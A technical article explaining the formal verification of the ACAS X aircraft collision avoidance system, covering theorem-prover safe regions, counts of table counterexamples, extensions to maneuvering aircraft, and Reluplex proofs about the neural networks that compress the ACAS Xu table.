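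In the extended 2016 paper by Jeannin and colleagues, the computation took about eight days on a cluster of 10 nodes with 48 cores each. Even if that covered only one pass through the grid, each core checked nearly 2,000 cut-points a second. Because the pilot's delay and acceleration are symbols in the theorems, the team could repeat the comparison under 16 settings without redoing the proofs.

### Counterexamples and unresolvable states

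The table's advisory can fail the check even when no better advisory is available. The team therefore counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory fails the condition and another available advisory passes it. If every advisory fails, the state is unresolvable. The aircraft may already be too close to maneuver, or an advisory that would work may fail because the condition is too strict.

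Jeannin and colleagues published the first full results for run 13 in 2015:

| Pilot's response | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.64 billion (2.4%) | 632.95 billion (97.6%) |
| After 3 s | 15.16 billion (2.3%) | 633.43 billion (97.7%) |

The 97.7% includes both states in which the table's advisory was provably safe and states in which every advisory failed, including the table's. The 2015 results do not separate the two groups, so they do not give the share of provably safe advisories.

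In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues counted counterexamples to the safe condition separately from unresolvable states. Across 16 settings, they found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples and between 10.4 and 13.5 billion unresolvable states. Under the assumptions of the 2015 analysis, a three-second delay and a free acceleration of g/3, there were 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable states.

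These counts are close to the 2015 ones, but the total number of states is different. The 2016 paper describes the safe comparison as limited to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was COC, while the 2015 paper gives a total of 648 billion. Neither paper explains the difference. Counterexamples make up about 2.3% of the larger total and 7.6% of the smaller one. In the 2016 figures, roughly 86% of the states checked had an advisory that passed.

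These percentages do not measure collision risk, because the designers placed cut-points closer together where encounters may be more dangerous, and the grid includes aircraft climbing at 10,000 ft/min. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues report that the next version of ACAS X, run 14, gave needlessly unsafe advice in a small part of the state space, but that nobody knew how often aircraft pass through those states on the way to a collision.

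Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were also harmless. When the team ran test encounters based on them through the full system, ACAS X resolved many by issuing another advisory later. The safeable condition, which allows for such corrections, left far fewer counterexamples. In the table below, "3 s, then 5 s" means that the pilot starts following the first advisory after three seconds and the second one five seconds after the start. Free acceleration is the maximum vertical acceleration the pilot may use before responding.

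| Free acceleration | 0 s, then 1 s | 1 s, then 2 s | 3 s, then 5 s | 5 s, then 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 266.3 million | 99.7 million | 39.2 million | 31.6 million |
| g/6 | 310.0 million | 117.2 million | 101.4 million | 164.9 million |
| g/3 | 353.2 million | 138.6 million | 277.7 million | 544.7 million |
| g/2 | 398.9 million | 163.6 million | 668.8 million | 898.7 million |

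A slower pilot response leaves more states in which no advisory passes, and those states no longer count as counterexamples. In the top row, the number of these unresolvable states rises from 11.03 to 11.64 billion, so the drop in counterexamples with slower pilots does not show an improvement in safety.

The last column contains both the lowest and the highest count. The highest is 28 times the lowest, and the only difference between the two cases is how hard the pilot might maneuver. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume that a pilot accelerates at g/2 for the whole delay.

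### An advisory that causes the near miss

In one counterexample to the safe condition, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min (33 ft/s). The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft higher, and is descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). The aircraft are flying head-on and closing at 200 ft/s, so they will be within 500 ft of each other horizontally from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds. The table's advisory is "do not climb".

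Without an advisory, the ownship would keep climbing and the height difference would change by 33 + 25 = 58 ft/s. The aircraft would reach the same altitude after 10.3 seconds, while still 1,931 ft apart horizontally. When they came within 500 ft horizontally, after 17.5 seconds, the ownship would be 58 × 17.5 − 600 = 415 ft above the intruder.

Now suppose the pilot obeys immediately and slows the climb at g/4, or 8.05 ft/s². The ownship levels off after 4.1 seconds, having gained 33²/(2 × 8.05) = 67.6 ft. From then on, the intruder's height above the ownship is

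600 − 67.6 − 25*t* = 532.4 − 25*t*.

| Time (s) | Horizontal distance (ft) | Intruder's relative height, original climb (ft) | Intruder's relative height, obeying (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | +600 | +600 |
| 4.1 | 3,180 | +362 | +430 |
| 10.3 | 1,931 | 0 | +274 |
| 17.5 | 500 | −415 | +95 |
| 20 | 0 | −560 | +32 |
| 22.5 | 500, moving apart | −705 | −30 |

The pilot who obeys has an NMAC that lasts the full five seconds.

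The arithmetic check gives the same answer without tracing the flight path. For "do not climb" to be safe here, the intruder must stay more than 100 ft above the ownship until 22.5 seconds, so it would have to start more than 67.6 + 25 × 22.5 + 100 = 730 ft above. It starts only 600 ft above, so the advisory fails. CL1500 passes because, even if the pilot reduces the climb rate to exactly 1,500 ft/min, the height difference changes by 50 ft/s, and the ownship gets safely above any intruder that starts less than 50 × 17.5 − 100 = 775 ft higher.

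ACAS X could still correct the mistake. If it ordered a climb of 1,500 ft/min after five seconds and the pilot responded at once, the ownship would be about 179 ft above the intruder when they came close. But the pilot would have received orders to stop climbing and, seconds later, to climb. Jeannin and colleagues consider the first advisory critical in practice because such changes are undesirable.

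### An advisory that no follow-up can correct

In one counterexample to the safeable condition, both aircraft are descending, the ownship at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft higher. They are closing slowly, at 90 ft/s, and will be close enough horizontally for an NMAC from 12.6 to 19.6 seconds. The table's advisory is "maintain descent". The pilot starts to follow it after five seconds and can start to follow a second advisory after seven.

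By then the intruder is only 183 ft above, and neither of the strongest corrections works:

- **A descent of 2,500 ft/min** is still slower than the intruder's. The intruder comes within 100 ft vertically after about 16.6 seconds.
- **A climb of 2,500 ft/min**, started at an acceleration of g/3, takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude. It is only about 78 ft above the intruder when the aircraft come close horizontally.

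If the first advisory had been CL1500, the pilot would have started pulling up two seconds sooner, at g/4. If the same strong climb had followed, the ownship would have been about 184 ft above the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues list both CL1500 and "do not descend" as safeable in this state.

This is stronger evidence of a bad entry than the "do not climb" case, because the failure occurs whether or not ACAS X issues another advisory. It also doesn't require an erratic pilot, because the setting allows almost no free acceleration. It does assume that the intruder keeps descending at 3,000 ft/min.

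### No advisory when one would help

COC needs a different check because it doesn't ask the pilot to go in any particular direction. In the 2015 analysis, the program considered the hardest climb the pilot might make before ACAS X could intervene, followed by an order to descend at 1,500 ft/min. It then considered the hardest descent, followed by an order to climb at the same rate. COC fails the check if the intruder is in the area between these two paths, allowing for the size of the NMAC zone.

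In an example from Jeannin and colleagues, the ownship is flying level and the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally, 1,000 ft higher, and descending at 3,000 ft/min. Their relative horizontal speed is 20 ft/s, so the aircraft remain within 500 ft of each other horizontally for about 32 seconds. The table outputs COC.

In the worst case, the pilot uses the next second to pull up at g/3. ACAS X then orders a descent of 1,500 ft/min, which the pilot starts immediately at g/4. The intruder descends twice as fast and comes within 100 ft vertically after 31.6 seconds, just before the aircraft separate horizontally. If ACAS X had ordered the descent at the start, the intruder would have been about 152 ft above when they separated horizontally.

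Waiting one second therefore loses about 70 ft. But ACAS X would have half a minute to strengthen the descent to 2,500 ft/min, and a few seconds at that rate would be enough to avoid the NMAC. The 2015 analysis did not allow for this strengthening. The team suspected its regions were too conservative, particularly for COC.

### What changed in ACAS X

One counterexample resembles the "do not climb" case, but the intruder starts 1,200 ft higher and both aircraft have vertical speeds of 3,000 ft/min. An inspection of the table showed that inaccurate estimation of the horizontal timing was a major cause. Jeannin and colleagues credit this counterexample with prompting engineers to improve that part of the system, and the work was under way in 2015.

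Timing matters a great deal in the case worked out above. If those aircraft had met after ten seconds instead of 20, "Do not climb" would have been good advice, because the original climb would have caused an NMAC and leveling off would have left more than 250 ft between them.

However, Jeannin and colleagues write that the ACAS X team had independently found the behavior in that case through simulation and was addressing it in a later revision. The same starting state also appears in their analysis of run 12, so the problem was known before the full comparison of run 13. The comparison added coverage by testing every cut-point, including ones that a simulated encounter might never reach. For each counterexample, it also identified an alternative that provably works in the model.

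Work on run 14 led to another change, a more stable tracker in later versions of ACAS X. Kouskoulas and colleagues studied the states where ACAS X gave unsafe advice and concluded that noise in its tracking software was part of the problem. In one encounter, the horizontal distance fell from 600 to 500 ft within seconds, while the tracker's estimate appeared to rise from 50 to 800 ft. The instability came from converting the direct distance between the aircraft into a horizontal one.

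### Between the cut-points

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the tables, "but not a verification", because it gives no guarantee for the interpolated states that make up almost all of a real flight. The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and leaves out the online scores, the corrections that ACAS X applies in flight. Including them would have made an already enormous calculation several orders of magnitude larger.

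The safe regions are not tied to the grid, so the same formula can check any individual state. Checking every state in a cell is harder, where a cell is the block of space between neighboring cut-points. Engineers need to know which advisories the software can choose within the cell, and whether each one is safe in every state where the software would choose it.

If the same advisory has the best score at every corner of a cell, it also has the best average score everywhere inside. Jeannin and colleagues consider it enough to check the corners in that case. But safe corners do not guarantee a safe interior, because the edge of a safe region is curved and a point between two safe points can be unsafe. In the previous section's CL1500 example with an immediate response, an intruder 130 ft below the ownship is in the safe region at horizontal distances of 0 and 3,000 ft, but not at 1,500 ft.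 Those points are farther apart than neighboring cut-points in that part of the table, but a full proof would still have to rule out unsafe points between safe corners within a cell.

Cells with different advisories at their corners are harder to check, because interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any corner and that the corner checks may never have tested. The team proposed flagging a cell if some advisory is unsafe in part of it and has the best score in part of it, even if the two parts might not overlap. Engineers could then sample the flagged cell or split it into smaller ones and repeat the check. A cell that is not flagged is proved safe throughout in the model, because no unsafe advisory can have the best score there. The team had a way to turn this check into a series of simpler optimization problems, but the 2016 paper left guarantees for interpolated values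 to future work.

Later work suggests that these mixed cells deserve attention. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes similar checks on neural networks, which give an output for every state without a grid. Many of the counterexamples were at the boundary between two advisories. In one case, the boundary between "climb" and "descend" would have had to pass through a single point to avoid counterexamples. An interpolated table also has such boundaries, which run through the cells whose corners have different advisories.

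### Building the regions into the system

A list of billions of counterexamples is not a repair. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself:

| Proposal | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add a prohibitive penalty for unsafe advisories when calculating the table | Feeds the safety analysis directly into the optimization | Someone has to decide how large the penalty should be |
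| Check the final advisory in flight and replace it if it fails | Gives a strong guarantee whenever the model's assumptions hold | Requires an additional decision component |
| Add safety as another online score | Uses machinery that ACAS X already has | Its weight, and its interaction with other online scores, need further study |

A penalty in the table acts only at the cut-points, so interpolation could still produce an unsafe advisory between them. The safety score and the replacement check would both evaluate the actual encounter, including between cut-points. Only the replacement check would strictly block an unsafe advisory, because other scores could outweigh the safety score.

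In May 2016, Kouskoulas and colleagues tried the third approach with run 14. They built a safety controller from related proofs in another theorem prover, Coq, and connected it to ACAS X as an online score. The controller doesn't interfere if it could wait until its next decision and still guarantee safety. Otherwise, it favors a provably safe strategy from a set of seven climb or descend strategies. If none of the seven is provably safe, it favors the one with the largest worst-case vertical separation.

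They tested it in simulated encounters that passed through states where following run 14's advice could lead to an NMAC. When sensor noise stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, the controller prevented every NMAC. They then added noise that the proofs did not allow for. ACAS X alone had an NMAC in about 90% of the encounters, and the combined system in about 45%. The controller did even better without the ACAS X logic. The combined system did not reverse more advisories than ACAS X alone.

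These encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the drop from 90% to 45% is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. It does show that the third proposal was technically feasible and could help even when the model's assumptions failed.

No public evidence shows that the FAA adopted any of the three proposals. RTCA and EUROCAE published the ACAS Xa standard in October 2018, more than two years after the experiment, as DO-385 and ED-256 respectively. The second volume of ED-256 contains the algorithm design description, where any safe-region check in the final system would have to appear.

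## Extending the proofs to maneuvering aircraft

Jeannin and colleagues proved their regions safe only for intruders that never turn or change their climb rate, but real intruders do both. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between the two pilots. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory instead calculated the positions each aircraft could reach.

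### The encounter as a game

In the first proofs, the intruder had no choices, and the theorem covered every choice a compliant ownship pilot could make. Once the intruder can maneuver, a good response for the ownship depends on what the intruder might do, so the logic has to separate the two pilots' choices.

Differential game logic (dGL) extends dL with an operator, a raised *d*, that gives the choices inside it to the other player. For example, in

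`( a := *; ?(−Aₒ ≤ a ≤ Aₒ) )ᵈ`

the ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration *a* no greater than the aircraft's limit Aₒ. Choices outside the operator belong to an opponent. The formula P → [α]Q now means that the ownship's pilot has a winning strategy from every state where P is true. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing accelerations that makes Q true whatever the opponent does, and here Q is the absence of an NMAC.

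When the intruder can climb and descend, the moves come in this order:

1. The opponent picks an advisory, which can have any direction and target as long as the encounter is in its safe region.
2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration of up to Aₒ in either direction.
3. The intruder's pilot picks a vertical acceleration of up to Aᵢ in either direction.
4. The aircraft fly for any length of time.

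The opponent can repeat the last two steps any number of times before the game returns to the first, and the ownship's pilot has to keep the same acceleration during these repetitions. Cleaveland and colleagues chose this order because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship's pilot cannot count on seeing each change in acceleration. They gave the choice of advisory to the opponent so that the theorem would cover every advisory that passes the test. If the ownship's side chose, the theorem would show only that one good advisory exists.

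### Why the ownship needs the greater acceleration

Suppose the ownship can accelerate vertically at up to g/4 and the intruder at up to g/2. Both are flying level, with the intruder 1,000 ft below. The intruder can match any vertical acceleration by the ownship and add another g/4, or 8.05 ft/s², toward it. This closes the gap to 100 ft in about 15 seconds, or about 31 seconds if the aircraft start 4,000 ft apart vertically. If the aircraft take at least that long to meet horizontally, the intruder can time its maneuver to cause an NMAC. The ownship therefore has no winning strategy, and the theorem is false.

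The proof therefore assumes that Aₒ ≥ *b* + Aᵢ, where *b* is the minimum acceleration for complying with an advisory. The winning strategy is to accelerate at *b* + Aᵢ in the advised direction until the vertical separation is changing at the target rate, then at Aᵢ. Even if the intruder accelerates as hard as it can in the same direction, the ownship accelerates relative to it at *b* until it reaches the target rate, then maintains that rate. The relative motion is never worse than the nominal trajectory in the first proofs, so the safe region from those proofs still applies.

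In the earlier CL1500 case, the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft/min toward a level intruder at the same altitude. With *b* and Aᵢ both g/4, the ownship must be able to accelerate at g/2. If it can, the advisory is still safe beyond 5,606 ft, even though the intruder may now climb or descend.

This result depends much more on the pilot than the first proofs did, where complying with the advisory was enough to be safe. In the game, the pilot has to follow the winning strategy, and an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" doesn't tell them what that strategy is. If the intruder climbs as hard as it can throughout, the ownship is climbing at about 6,400 ft/min by the time it is 100 ft above the intruder, more than twice the rate in ACAS X's strongest climb advisory. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate, and it leaves out the pilot's delay in responding.

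### Three classes of model

Cleaveland and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove theorems for seven models. The three classes follow the stages of the earlier proofs: safe forever (infinite-time), safe for a time ε (bounded-time), and safeable.

| Class | Intruder's maneuvers | Steps in the proof script | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-time | None | 163 | 18 |
| Infinite-time | Vertical | 196 | 35 |
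| Infinite-time | Horizontal | 242 | 35 |
| Bounded-time | None | 540 | 112 |
| Bounded-time | Vertical | 724 | 319 |
| Safeable | None | 3,402 | 1,786 |
| Safeable | Vertical | 2,782 | 1,404 |

No model lets the intruder maneuver both vertically and horizontally, and the ownship never turns in any of them.

In the horizontal model, the intruder can change the closing speed at will between zero and a maximum. The speed cannot be negative, so the intruder cannot turn around to chase the ownship. This model needs a stricter safe region. For example, suppose the ownship is descending at 500 ft/min under the advisory "do not descend at more than 500 ft/min", and a level intruder is 400 ft lower and 2,000 ft ahead. At a constant closing speed of 500 ft/s, the intruder flies past in five seconds, while the ownship descends only 42 ft, so the advisory passes the original test. But if the intruder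 can slow the approach and stay below, the ownship reaches the NMAC zone after 36 seconds, so the advisory fails the new test.

The ownship's pilot has more information in the bounded-time vertical model. The pilot estimates a limit on the intruder's acceleration and can revise the estimate if the intruder exceeds it. This estimate could be a worst case or a value the two aircraft agree on. The pilot can also respond when the vertical separation rate is about to leave the intended range.

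The safeable vertical model is closest to how ACAS X works, but it requires the own aircraft to be much more maneuverable than the intruder. Its upper limit on relative acceleration must exceed *b* + 2Aᵢ. With the usual values of g/2 for that limit and g/4 for *b*, the intruder's acceleration, Aᵢ, must be less than g/8. An intruder whose pilot responds normally to an ACAS X advisory accelerates at g/4 or more, so the theorem does not cover it. A higher limit would include that intruder, but it would also widen the range of flights the region has to allow for.

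The safeable models address one gap in the earlier work by Jeannin's team, which had not proved that ACAS X could always find another safeable advisory when ε ran out. Cleaveland and colleagues state that their safeable region guarantees a suitable follow-up advisory, because the region's definition requires one.

### Envelopes for accelerating aircraft

In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) instead separated the horizontal and vertical questions. A horizontal analysis first finds the time intervals when the aircraft might be within 500 ft of each other. A vertical test then checks whether they are more than 100 ft apart in altitude throughout those intervals.

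The vertical test uses a sequence of maneuvers for each aircraft. Each maneuver has a duration, a target range of vertical speeds and limits on acceleration. The pilot can fly in any way within those limits, so the aircraft's possible altitudes form an envelope that widens over time. The envelope's upper and lower edges consist of parabolas and straight lines, like the nominal trajectory in the first proofs.

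Suppose an intruder starts 600 ft above the ownship and may descend at up to 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship may climb at up to 500 ft/min. If both could reach those rates instantly, the gap between their envelopes would shrink by 33.3 ft/s and reach 100 ft after 15 seconds. The encounter is safe if any horizontal conflict ends before then.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved in Coq that each aircraft stays within its envelope and that the test correctly establishes whether the envelopes are far enough apart. The test needs only arithmetic, because the gap between two edges is always a quadratic or linear function of time. They used Coq partly because no version of KeYmaera with scripting was available at the time. They had to develop their own lemmas about vertical motion, but Coq could handle the trigonometry of turns.

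Cleaveland and colleagues object that this test requires knowing the intruder's full sequence of maneuvers in advance, whereas their games do not. A single maneuver can be loose enough to permit unrestricted vertical flight, which narrows the difference. But looser maneuvers produce wider envelopes, so fewer encounters pass the test.

### What the vertical test found in ACAS X

Of these extensions, only the 2017 test has a published comparison against a real ACAS X table. The team developed it to evaluate run 15, which they describe as the final version of the system. They reported results from a prototype for encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X and coordinate their advisories. The earlier regions could not cover these encounters.

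Kouskoulas and colleagues collected the advisories for both aircraft at 589,560 of the table's cut-points. They assumed pilots begin to respond five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after each later one. Neither aircraft turned, so this comparison did not use the method's ability to handle turns.

At 29,295 points, or about 5%, the test could not guarantee that ACAS X's advisories were safe but could guarantee that a different combination was. The team then ran these cases through full ACAS X simulations, and 3,301 ended in an NMAC. The points were a selected subset of the table, so the 5% is not an estimate of the failure rate for the whole table or for real traffic.

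All 3,301 cases had a closing speed between 10 and 200 ft/s. In one, the aircraft were on nearly parallel paths, with the ownship descending at 2,500 ft/min and the intruder at 8,500 ft/min. ACAS X advised the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical speed, and they had an NMAC after 12 seconds. According to the test, the encounter would have been safe if the ownship had maintained its descent and the intruder had received the "do not descend" advisory.

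Kouskoulas and colleagues traced the pattern to a flaw in the system's assumptions about how long two aircraft can remain close horizontally. At 100 ft/s, an intruder can take ten seconds to cross the NMAC zone. They wrote that engineers were addressing the problem in the final system.

Cleaveland and colleagues do not report comparing the ACAS X table with their games, but their infinite-time vertical model uses the same region as the first proofs. A head-on table entry that passed the original immediate-response check therefore also passes when the intruder climbs or descends, if the ownship's pilot can fly the winning strategy.

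### The timing of turns

For turning aircraft, the vertical test requires the times when horizontal conflict is possible. Kouskoulas's group published a Coq proof about this timing in 2020. *Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) extends this work and considers an aircraft that turns along a circular arc and then flies straight. The aircraft's turn radius, final heading and speed are known only to within ranges, and its speed can vary throughout.

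The main result gives the earliest and latest times at which the aircraft can reach a given point. Of all the allowed paths to that point, the one with the largest turn radius is the longest. The aircraft therefore arrives earliest by flying the shortest path at the highest speed, and latest by flying the longest path at the lowest speed.

In one example, a point is 10,000 ft ahead of an aircraft and 10,000 ft to its left. The aircraft's turn radius is between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, its speed is between 200 and 250 ft/s, and it can turn by up to 90°.

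| Path | Curved part (ft) | Straight part (ft) | Total (ft) | Arrival time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 5,000 ft, at 250 ft/s | 4,636 | 10,000 | 14,636 | 58.5 |
| Radius 10,000 ft, at 200 ft/s | 15,708 | 0 | 15,708 | 78.5 |

If another aircraft can reach the same point between 70 and 90 seconds, the two can collide there only between 70 and 78.5 seconds, when both could be there. The Coq theorem proves that they cannot collide at that point at any time outside this overlap.

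That leaves infinitely many other points where the paths might cross. Checking only a sample of them could miss a collision, so the 2022 paper adds a way to calculate a time interval that covers the whole area. The interval can be longer than necessary but cannot omit a possible collision time. Engineers could use this interval in the vertical test for encounters that combine turns with climbs or descents. The proof library contains about 40,000 lines, many of them about geometry that is obvious on paper, such as which of two tangent lines an aircraft can follow out of a turn.

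### Generating the explicit regions automatically

Extending a proof to another maneuver takes a lot of manual work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) estimates that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and gives a similar figure for the KeYmaera X proof about turns in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (Adler and Jeannin). The active-corners method automates one part of this work, the step from an implicit region to an explicit formula.

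The method starts with a path and a shape that moves along it without rotating, such as the rectangular side view of the NMAC zone. At each point on the path, two opposite corners, called the active corners, trace the edges of the area that the shape sweeps through. The slope of the path determines which corners are active. When a rectangle moves down and to the right, its lower left and upper right corners are active. When it starts to climb, the upper left and lower right corners become active instead.

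Tracing only the corners would miss a small notch where they change, so the method also adds the whole shape at that point. This is why the bottom of the NMAC zone forms part of the edge of the original ACAS X region at the lowest point of the trajectory.

Kheterpal and colleagues implemented the method in Python and compared it with quantifier elimination in Mathematica:

| Example | Active corners | Quantifier elimination |
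|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, all values numeric | 0.13 s | 0.04 s |
| ACAS X, all values symbolic | 0.57 s | 1.1 s |
| UAV turn, all values numeric | 0.48 s | 2,381 s, wrong answer |
| UAV turn, all values symbolic | 45 s | Unfinished after 8 hours |

For ACAS X the two are close, so the advantage lies mainly in turns. The ACAS X trajectory in this test had only one parabola and one straight line, without the pilot delay or follow-up advisories that made the full proofs difficult. The wrong answer is notable because the KeYmaera X proofs also rely on Mathematica for quantifier elimination. But those proofs use polynomial formulas, which the method is designed for, while the paper classifies the UAV turn as non-polynomial.

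The method handles only two-dimensional motion and polygons, so the team had to replace the UAV's circular safety zone with a slightly larger hexagon. They proved by hand that the explicit and implicit regions match, but the program does not yet produce a proof that a theorem prover can check. The method also still requires a proof that the implicit region is safe.

### Carrying a proof over to the explicit region

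After the two regions are proved to match, the safety theorem still has to be transferred from one to the other. The ordinary substitution rule in dL does not apply, because it requires two formulas to match in every state. These match only under certain conditions, for instance that the advisory's direction is +1 or −1 and that some constants are not negative. In the original work, the transfer took more than 200 proof commands.

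In May 2026, Prebet and Platzer reduced this to 16 using differential refinement logic (dRL), which can express that one program refines another, meaning that it can reach only states the other can also reach. For example, `x := 1` refines `x := 1 ∪ x := 2`. A property that holds after every run of a program also holds after every run of any program that refines it, so a safety proof for the first carries over to the second.

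The only change to the ACAS X program is the test that an advisory must pass. Prebet and Platzer had to show that the required conditions hold whenever the program reaches that test. This is easy to show because the constants never change and every advisory has a direction of +1 or −1. KeYmaera X then automatically extends the local result to the whole program.

They applied the technique only to the simplest ACAS X model, in which the pilot responds immediately and the intruder does not maneuver. The technique also cannot directly justify a change that adds new behavior to a safe system, such as replacing a straight-flying intruder with one that can climb or turn. That change still needs its own safety proof.

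## Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu table, and proofs about their outputs

The proofs so far concerned ACAS Xa, which advises pilots only to climb or descend. ACAS Xu can also advise a turn. In the version researchers used in 2016, its score table for turns took more than 2 GB, and engineers doubted that certified avionics hardware could hold it. One proposed solution was to train a neural network to reproduce the scores and store the network instead of the table.

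Jeannin's team checked the ACAS Xa table one grid point at a time. A neural network has no cut-points and gives scores for every possible input, so the same method would leave nearly all of its behavior unexamined. Proofs about the network have to cover infinitely many inputs at once.

### Compressing the table

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes how to compress the ACAS Xu table into a neural network. At four bytes per number, a 2 GB table holds more than 500 million scores. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the table's scores and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Afterward, the aircraft needs to store only the parameters.

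The team trained the network to output the scores, not just the best advisory. This suits ACAS X, which may correct the scores in flight before comparing them. But a small error in a score can change which advisory ranks best.

Suppose the table's scores are 10 for COC and 12 for a left turn, and the lowest score wins. One network outputs 8.5 and 13.5, and another outputs 11.5 and 10.5. Every output is off by 1.5, so the usual error measure, the sum of squared errors, is 4.5 for both networks. But the second network reverses the ranking, so it would order a left turn instead of COC.

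Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss function, which penalizes some errors more than others. It gives extra weight to scoring the best advisory too high or another advisory too low, because those errors make a reversal more likely. If those errors counted ten times as much in the example, the second network's loss would be 45 and the first network's would still be 4.5, so training would favor the first. This makes reversals less common but doesn't eliminate them, so how often the network and table agree has to be checked separately.

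The network needed about a thousandth of the table's storage. In simulated encounters, it did slightly better than the table it was trained on, by the team's measures. This may be partly because its outputs vary smoothly, while the table requires interpolation between grid points.

### The 45 networks

Evaluating one large network takes time, so the researchers next divided the work among 45 small ones. The turn table depends on seven quantities:

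- the distance ρ from the ownship to the intruder
- the direction θ of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's
- the speeds of the ownship and the intruder
- the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The team fixed nine values of τ and five previous advisories and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3°. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

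Between the inputs and outputs are six hidden layers of 50 units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. If the result is negative, the neuron outputs zero instead. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*b*) = max(*b*, 0).

One network has 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 have just under 600,000, which take about 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

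These networks are research prototypes that approximate an early version of the turn table, not the tables in the standardized system. Proofs about them therefore do not verify ACAS Xu equipment.

### Two properties in full

In *Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues published the first proofs about the networks. They worked with experts on the system to write ten properties that the outputs should have. Each property restricts the scores for a region of inputs.

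Property 3 is about an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying toward the ownship. In feet, radians and feet per second, the region is

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980, *v*(int) ≥ 960.

Everywhere in it, COC must not have the lowest score:

min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < COC.

Property 2 is about a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship:

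ρ ≥ 55,947.691, *v*(own) ≥ 1,145, *v*(int) ≤ 60.

When the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away, COC (doing nothing) must not have the highest score, which marks the worst choice.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

A neuron is active if its weighted sum *b* is positive, in which case it outputs *b*, and inactive if *b* is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Once it is settled which neurons are active, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, and standard algorithms can solve the problem. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Reluplex tries to examine as few patterns as possible:

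1. **Negate the property.** Reluplex looks for an input in the region whose output breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the property holds.
2. **Write the network as constraints.** Each hidden neuron gets two variables, *b* for the weighted sum and *f* for the output. Linear equations connect the outputs of one layer to the sums in the next. The input region and the negated property add inequalities.
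3. **Solve the linear part.** Reluplex temporarily ignores the rule *f* = max(*b*, 0) and applies the simplex method. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations, picks a variable outside its permitted range and moves it inside, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If the linear constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample.
4. **Repair the neurons.** If simplex finds a solution, Reluplex checks the ReLU rule for each neuron. If every neuron obeys it, the solution is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise Reluplex changes *b* or *f* for one neuron that breaks the rule and goes back to simplex.
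5. **Split only when repairs keep failing.** If the same neuron needs repair again and again, Reluplex divides the problem in two. One case assumes *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, the other *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0. The property holds only if neither case has a solution.

This is called lazy splitting because a straightforward solver would instead split the problem at every neuron from the start. Reluplex also tightens the variables' ranges as it runs. If it shows that *b* is never negative in the region, that neuron is always active there and needs no split.

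### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 3, two hidden neurons and one output *y*:

*b*₁ = *x*, *b*₂ = *x* − 1, *y* = *f*₁ − 2*f*₂.

Is *y* always below 0.9? Reluplex would look for an input that makes *y* at least 0.9.

| Step | *x* and *b*₁ | *f*₁ | *b*₂ | *f*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise *f*₁ until *y* is 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
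| Repair neuron 1 by raising *b*₁ to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the middle row, the values satisfy the linear constraints, but neuron 1 violates the rule because its output should be zero. After the repair, both neurons satisfy the rule. The input *x* = 0.9 is a counterexample, and the search found it without splitting.

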